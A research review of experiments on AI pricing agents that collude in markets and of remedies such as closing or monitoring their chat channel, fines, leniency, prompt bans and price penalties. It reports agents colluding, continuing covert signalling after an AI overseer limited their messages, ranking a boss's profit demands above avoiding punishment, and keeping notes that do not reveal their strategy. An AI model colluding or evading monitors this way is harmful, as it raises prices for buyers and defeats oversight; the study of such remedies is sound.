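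How long collusion lasted also depended on how far back the agents could remember. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents with full memory colluded in 72% of episodes over the ten episodes after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five. Those that remembered only the last two stopped at once. Memories of colluding without a reward were not enough to keep the agents colluding.

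Cahyono ended this kind of collusion by lifting the message limit, which had made the rule impossible to follow. This worked better than punishment. Once complete logs could get through, pairs that had been colluding began to read them and then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

A price cartel has no such innocent explanation, and it is harder to sustain because a seller who keeps its price high gives up, in every round, the extra profit from undercutting. Cahyono's agents gave up nothing by accepting after the reward stopped. Even with the penalty, an agent earned the same whether it accepted or rejected correct work, since the 10 points it won by accepting offset the 10 it lost. The agents could still message each other after every change, so the experiment shows how long a shared habit lasts but not what happens when talk ends.

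### Persistence in AI pricing markets

Cahyono also tried replacing sellers in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, using GPT-6-Luna agents without chat. After 30 rounds, three of five pairs had reached prices between about 1.70 and 2.32, which Cahyono counted as collusive. Over the next ten rounds, these pairs stayed in that range in 30 of 30 rounds if both sellers remained, in 9 of 30 if one was new, and in 1 of 30 if both were. But the new sellers opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluding seller therefore moved prices out of the collusive range by raising them, which would not have helped buyers.

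Only one of the pricing tests described so far stopped AI sellers from chatting partway through. Wu and colleagues continued a GPT-4 run from round 400 without messages, and prices settled between 7 and 8. Pairs that never chat reach about 7 in that market anyway, so the run can't show whether the earlier chat had a lasting effect. A clearer test would use a market where AI sellers that can't chat stay near the competitive price, as Fonseca and Normann's groups of four did.

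Whether prices stay high after chat ends would probably depend on what the agents' prompts retain. Fish and colleagues' agents saw the last 100 rounds of prices, while those in Lee's mixed-model markets saw only 20. If AI sellers rely on their record, as Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna pairs did, high prices could fade as the rounds with chat drop out of the prompt. They could also last much longer, because each new round at the old price gives the agents another high price to copy.

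## Restricting and monitoring the channel

To keep talk from raising prices, a regulator or anyone else with control of the channel can close it, limit what sellers write in it, charge for messages, or read them and punish collusion. A regulator can also ignore the messages and penalise high prices. Experiments with people have mostly tested fines for talking, while those with AI agents have mostly tested warnings and penalties in markets with no channel. Only one experiment discussed here monitored a channel between AI sellers.

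### Closing or narrowing the channel

Closing the channel leaves sellers with only their prices to coordinate through. This works well against people who can't collude without communicating, such as the groups of four or more sellers in Fonseca and Normann's study. It works less well against an established cartel, because prices can stay high for many rounds after the channel closes.

With AI sellers, the benefit of closing the channel depends on what they charge when they cannot communicate. Lee's groups of four Claude or four Gemini agents captured most of the extra profit available to a monopolist even without a channel. In Neves and Bussmann's runs, pairs with chat charged less than pairs without it, so closing the channel would have hurt buyers.

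A restricted channel should let agents share useful information but not reach a full agreement to collude. The evidence from people is encouraging. Price announcements raise prices much less than free chat does, and hardly at all with three or more sellers. Cooper and Kühn found that sellers stopped making credible threats when they had to choose messages from a menu, even though the menu allowed threats.

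But these experiments removed everything except prices from the conversation. A competition authority would want a filter that blocks prices and lets the rest through. None of the experiments here tested such a filter on people or AI agents.

### Costly messages

In *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?*, Andersson and Wengström (2007) tested two-seller markets where non-binding messages were free, cheap or expensive. Sellers sent fewer messages when they had to pay for them, but their agreements were more stable and prices were significantly higher.

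A possible reason is that sellers who can talk at any time can also forgive a cheat, which weakens the threat of a price war. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1997 argument by McCutcheon that fines may stabilise cartels because they deter sellers from renegotiating an agreement but not from making it.

The payoffs in Bigoni and colleagues' own market show how this could work. Two sellers each earn 100 per round at the competitive price and 180 at the price that maximises their joint profit. If one of them undercuts an agreement to charge the higher price, it earns 296 for a round, 116 more than if it had kept to the agreement. Suppose they agree to respond to cheating with two rounds of competitive prices and then return to the high price. The price war costs each seller 2 × 80 = 160, which is more than the 116 gained by cheating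 and so is enough to deter it.

But once one seller has cheated, both would rather meet and call off the price war. If a meeting costs each of them more than 160, they won't meet, so the threat of a price war becomes believable. The first meeting is still worthwhile if it costs less than the 800 that the agreement brings in over ten rounds. A cost between 160 and 800 therefore protects the cartel, and a higher cost keeps it from forming.

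Forgiveness does not always weaken a cartel. In Cooper and Kühn's study, sellers colluded most when they could chat again after someone had cheated, apparently because they used the chat to scold each other. Charging for later messages would have suppressed the scolding as well as the forgiveness. Paying for a message might also make it more convincing, since a seller who plans to ignore an agreement has less reason to pay for messages about it.

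None of the AI experiments here charged sellers for messages.

### Fines, leniency and rewards

Sellers pay a fine only if they get caught. Many competition authorities also offer leniency, reducing or waiving the fine for a cartel member who reports the cartel.

In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, two sellers formed a cartel by both agreeing to open a communication window. They then used a fixed procedure to agree on a non-binding common price. Where fines applied, an authority could detect the cartel by chance in any round, and both members then paid a fixed fine. Sellers could also report their own cartel before or after seeing each other's prices.

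| Rule | Cartels | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for talking | Most common | Baseline |
| Fines | Fewer | Above the baseline |
| Fines, with leniency for the first to report | Fewer still | Below the price with fines alone, but not below the baseline |
| Fines, with a reward for reporting | Some, but systematically reported | Competitive |

Fines alone prevented some cartels but raised prices in the others by so much that buyers paid more on average. Bigoni and colleagues think this happened because sellers could use the fine to punish a partner who cheated. Reporting the cartel got both sellers fined, which made cheating riskier.

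Leniency removed that use of reports, but the cartels that still formed were more stable than cartels that faced no penalty. Sellers seem to have avoided cheating because they expected prices to collapse after someone cheated and reported. They were right, since these cartels almost never formed again. Rewards worked best because they made it profitable to betray a partner. Most cartels formed under this rule were attempts to collect the reward at the other seller's expense.

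*Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) found more favourable results for leniency. Fewer cartels formed with it, and those that did broke up sooner and were less successful at keeping prices above the competitive level. Both experiments found lower prices with leniency than with fines alone, but Bigoni and colleagues also compared leniency with having no penalty, and its results were disappointing in that comparison.

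Hinloopen and Soetevent disagree with Bigoni and colleagues about whether leniency makes the surviving cartels weaker or stronger. Hinloopen and Soetevent used fixed groups of three, while Bigoni and colleagues used pairs whose members changed from time to time. Sellers in Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment also could not report until the others had seen their prices, so they could not cheat and secure leniency at the same time.

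The sellers in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment could agree on a price but not on how to punish cheating. AI agents with a chat window can discuss anything, so experiments with free chat are a better guide to their behavior. According to *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025), those experiments do not clearly show that leniency works.

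### How sanctions change what sellers write

Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020), in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, let sellers write freely and had a person decide what counted as a cartel. From the second round on, groups of three sellers could chat for a minute before each round. The competitive price was 3, and the price that maximised joint profit was 9.

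In 23 groups, sellers could write whatever they liked without risk. In the other 50, a fourth participant played the competition authority. Each round had a 10% chance of an inspection, and sellers could also trigger one by reporting themselves. The authority then read all the chats and prices, decided how long a cartel had existed, and chose whether each seller paid no fine, half the fine or the full fine. The fines grew with the profits sellers had made since the last inspection. To encourage careful judgements, the researchers paid the authority for agreeing with an expert in competition law.

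| Rounds 2 to 25 | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a cartel, weighted by severity | 95% | 33% |
| Average price | 8.84 | 6.64 |
| Average price while a cartel existed | 8.97 | 7.84 |
| Share of the conversation explicitly about fixing prices | 32% | 9% |

The last row comes from an algorithm that sorted the words in the chats into 25 topics. Andres and colleagues counted a topic as explicit if the number 9 was among its ten most typical words, and two topics met this test.

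Sanctions made sellers more careful about what they wrote. They still discussed higher prices and profits but named specific prices less often. This vaguer talk was much less effective at raising prices. Without sanctions, the average price rose from 6.29 in round 1 to 8.46 in round 2, when the chat opened. With sanctions, it was 6.03 in both rounds.

Andres and colleagues estimate that less explicit talk accounts for only 0.39 points of the 2.2-point fall in prices, or about 18%, and this share could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The remaining 1.82 points do not depend on how explicitly sellers wrote, probably because many sellers feared a fine when they set their prices.

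With sanctions, prices were still 61% of the way from the competitive level to the joint-profit level. Prices in silent groups usually fall towards the competitive level, so Andres and colleagues suggest that vague talk kept prices from falling even though it could not raise them. They did not test this with a silent group. If they are right, closing the channel would have helped buyers more than policing it did.

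The kind of fine may explain why sanctions lowered prices here but raised them in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment. The fine in that experiment was a fixed amount and any meeting put sellers at risk of it, so a pair that had already met had no reason to settle for a moderate price. Here a seller could reduce the fine by writing less, charging less, or both. Garra describes a 2005 model by Harrington with the same logic, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually charges, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of sellers and how freely they could chat.

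Leniency again made little difference. Among the groups with sanctions, Andres and colleagues found no significant difference in cartels or prices between those with leniency and those without it.

### A monitor on the channel between AI sellers

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* tested a monitored channel in the auction with five AI sellers and five AI buyers. Another AI agent, the overseer, read all the sellers' messages each round and scored them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). The researchers told the sellers about the monitoring and warned them that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. A score of 4 limited all sellers to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

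In some sessions, the sellers also received a message from their chief executive. It said that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any seller that did not keep healthy profit margins.

The table compares these conditions with the silent and unwatched sessions. The last two columns are estimates made in the same way as before.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold | Buyers' total gain |
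|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 87.71 | 613 | about 79 | about 980 |
| Channel | 90.52 | 451 | about 43 | about 410 |
| Channel with overseer | 86.24 | 365 | about 58 | about 800 |
| Channel with pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 | about 23 | about 90 |
| Channel with overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 | about 28 | about 110 |

Without pressure, the overseer lowered the average price by 4.28, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The price was also slightly lower than with no channel, but that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2 by a rough calculation from the published intervals). Buyers seem to have gained about twice as much as with an unwatched channel, but less than with no channel, because fewer trades took place.

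The experiment does not show which part of the remedy worked. Sellers with an overseer were warned from the start, had their messages read and, after a violation, could send only very short messages. Despite the warning, they openly discussed prices at first. After the limit took effect, they kept signalling to each other, but their asking prices became less alike, perhaps because they could no longer explain their plans. To separate the effects, researchers would need sessions with only the warning and sessions with only the limit.

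When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the overseer made no visible difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers put satisfying their boss ahead of avoiding punishment. But the pressure gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, whatever the others did. The executive's message said that management was tracking the price of completed trades, so a seller could look successful while selling very little. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that sellers under pressure may have been less willing to lower their prices. If so, these sessions are weak evidence on whether collusion survives monitoring, but they show that an owner's instructions can raise prices in a way that monitoring messages cannot prevent.

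### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, which can be used even when agents can't talk to each other. Three experiments tested one in markets without communication, and their results differed widely. Two of the experiments also tested a penalty based on prices or output.

| Experiment | Measure | No remedy | Written instruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
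| Keppo and colleagues | Price (competitive level 1.47) | 2.31 | 1.04 | – |
| Garra | Price index | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Collusion tier, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. Their average price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, or 1.04, just above the cost of 1. The agents followed the instruction but overshot. Each earns about 2 per round at that price, compared with 22 at the competitive price, and few firms would choose to give up that much profit. Keppo and colleagues likewise doubt that firms would want to use such prompts, or that an authority could check whether they did. The experiment had only five markets per condition.

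Garra warned two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in their prompts that someone was monitoring the market. With the instructions that favour high prices, the price index fell by more than half, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the instructions that mention undercutting, prices were already below the competitive price, and the warning did not lower them further.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a written ban on collusion and market division had almost no effect. They used a Cournot market where two agents sell two products and can collude by each taking one. They rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the sellers specialised, and how much more one seller dominated each product, than at the competitive benchmark. The ban lowered the share of severe cases from 50% to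 44%, with 90 runs per condition.

Instructions not to collude had opposite effects on GPT-5-mini in two of these experiments. It cut its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude, but its average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prohibited collusion. This is probably because the first task has an obvious solution, since an agent in a pricing market can avoid collusion by lowering its price. In a market with two products, it has to recognise that its own specialisation might count as market division. The wording of the instructions also differed, and the second result comes from only 15 runs per condition.

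### Penalising prices instead of talk

Rules on outcomes don't require anyone to read messages or trust agents to follow instructions. They make collusion less profitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the basic condition as

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion per round

where p is the probability that the system catches the collusion and S is the expected loss when it does. If collusion adds 80 per round and the system catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 160.

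The enforcement program tracked each seller's output and market share. When the pattern looked like market division, it issued the seller a public warning, then fined the seller 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspended the seller. Sellers could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. Each round, the agents saw a notice of their current status. Severe cases fell to 5.6%, and the average tier fell for all six combinations of models.

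The system issued sellers 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The threat of a fine evidently did not deter most agents from dividing the market.

It is less clear how much buyers would have gained. The program penalised specialisation, and the researchers measured success largely by specialisation, so agents could improve their score by spreading their output over both products without producing more in total. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests some real competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

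Garra penalised high prices directly. In each round, a seller's overcharge above the competitive price added to a running total of damages. The higher the average market price, the greater the chance of detection. Garra did not fine sellers at random but subtracted the expected penalty from the profit that each agent saw:

reported profit = profit − probability of detection × accumulated damages

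A seller that kept its price high would therefore lose profit even if nothing else changed. The agents did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a penalty. But under the instructions that favour high prices, the price index still fell from 0.57 to 0.08, and by the end the penalty took less than 5% of these sellers' profit. The agents apparently moved away from high prices because those prices earned them less, so the penalty is useful where a written warning might not reach or persuade every agent.

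Garra's most effective remedy added a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The two AI sellers' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the new competitive benchmark of about 1.38. But an extra seller increases competition even when nobody is colluding, and a regulator would have to find someone willing to sell at random prices. Garra ran seven markets per condition with one model and calls the results exploratory.

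Another option is to check each price before it takes effect. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) compared three versions in a market with two sellers, in which a regulator only recorded prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while the request for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three versions and set them just below the regulator's cap. A rule that works for one model can therefore fail for another, and firms can change models at any time.

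All of these rules also depend on a benchmark, the competitive outcome, which the researchers could calculate because they had written the demand formula themselves. An authority overseeing a real market has to estimate it from uncertain data on costs and demand. If the authority sets the benchmark too low, it punishes firms for passing on higher costs, and if it sets the benchmark too high, it permits some collusion. Sethi's proposal to test pricing programs in simulated markets would avoid part of this problem, as long as the programs behave the same way in the test as in the real market.

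### What a closed or filtered channel costs

Competing firms have legitimate reasons to communicate, such as developing a technical standard or running a joint research project, and their AI agents might need a channel for the same purposes. A complete ban would end this cooperation along with any collusion. None of these experiments measures that loss, because the sellers had nothing useful to discuss except how to earn more from buyers. The experiments therefore understate the harm of closing the channel.

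Filtering out talk about prices would preserve more of this cooperation, but it could miss collusion that grows out of it. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) found that people who could make binding agreements in one market also reached prices above the competitive level in another. They did not need to discuss prices in the second market or even meet there repeatedly, so a filter would have found nothing suspicious. The paper's theory predicts that the effect is most likely at intermediate levels of competition, and its results support this.

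A filter would also miss collusion that involves no messages. If an authority certified Lee's Claude and Gemini markets as safe because the message log contained no collusive messages, buyers would still pay close to the monopoly price or more.

### The case for keeping a readable channel

Agents can collude in silence, which is also an argument for letting them talk where someone can read their messages. American courts almost always need evidence of communication, which sellers leave behind when they agree on a price in a chat window but not when they reach the same price in silence.

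Anto and Vazquez compared three other kinds of written record that AI agents leave: private notes, public explanations of prices, and a standard form on which agents disclosed their own strategy. Agents wrote all three for their own purposes, not to inform an auditor, and none reliably revealed what an agent was doing. The form was the clearest.

Messages between sellers should be more revealing than notes, because a message can't coordinate prices unless the other seller understands it, and an investigator can often understand it too. In Andres and colleagues' experiment, students who saw the chats and prices agreed with the legal expert 76% of the time on whether a seller had taken part in a cartel. That is useful but far from reliable, and the students could have reached some of that agreement from the prices alone.

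Very tight limits on messages make monitoring harder. The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study kept trying to coordinate after the five-character limit took effect, but their messages were much harder to interpret than their earlier open discussion of prices. Such a limit may make coordination less effective, but it may also remove the best evidence of it.

A log protects buyers only if someone reads it and acts on it, and until then sellers may charge much more than they would without a channel. In Fonseca and Normann's groups of four, chat raised prices so much that buyers would be better off if sellers couldn't talk, unless a very effective authority was policing them. But if AI sellers already charge close to the monopoly price without talking, closing their channel would save buyers little and leave investigators with no messages to read.
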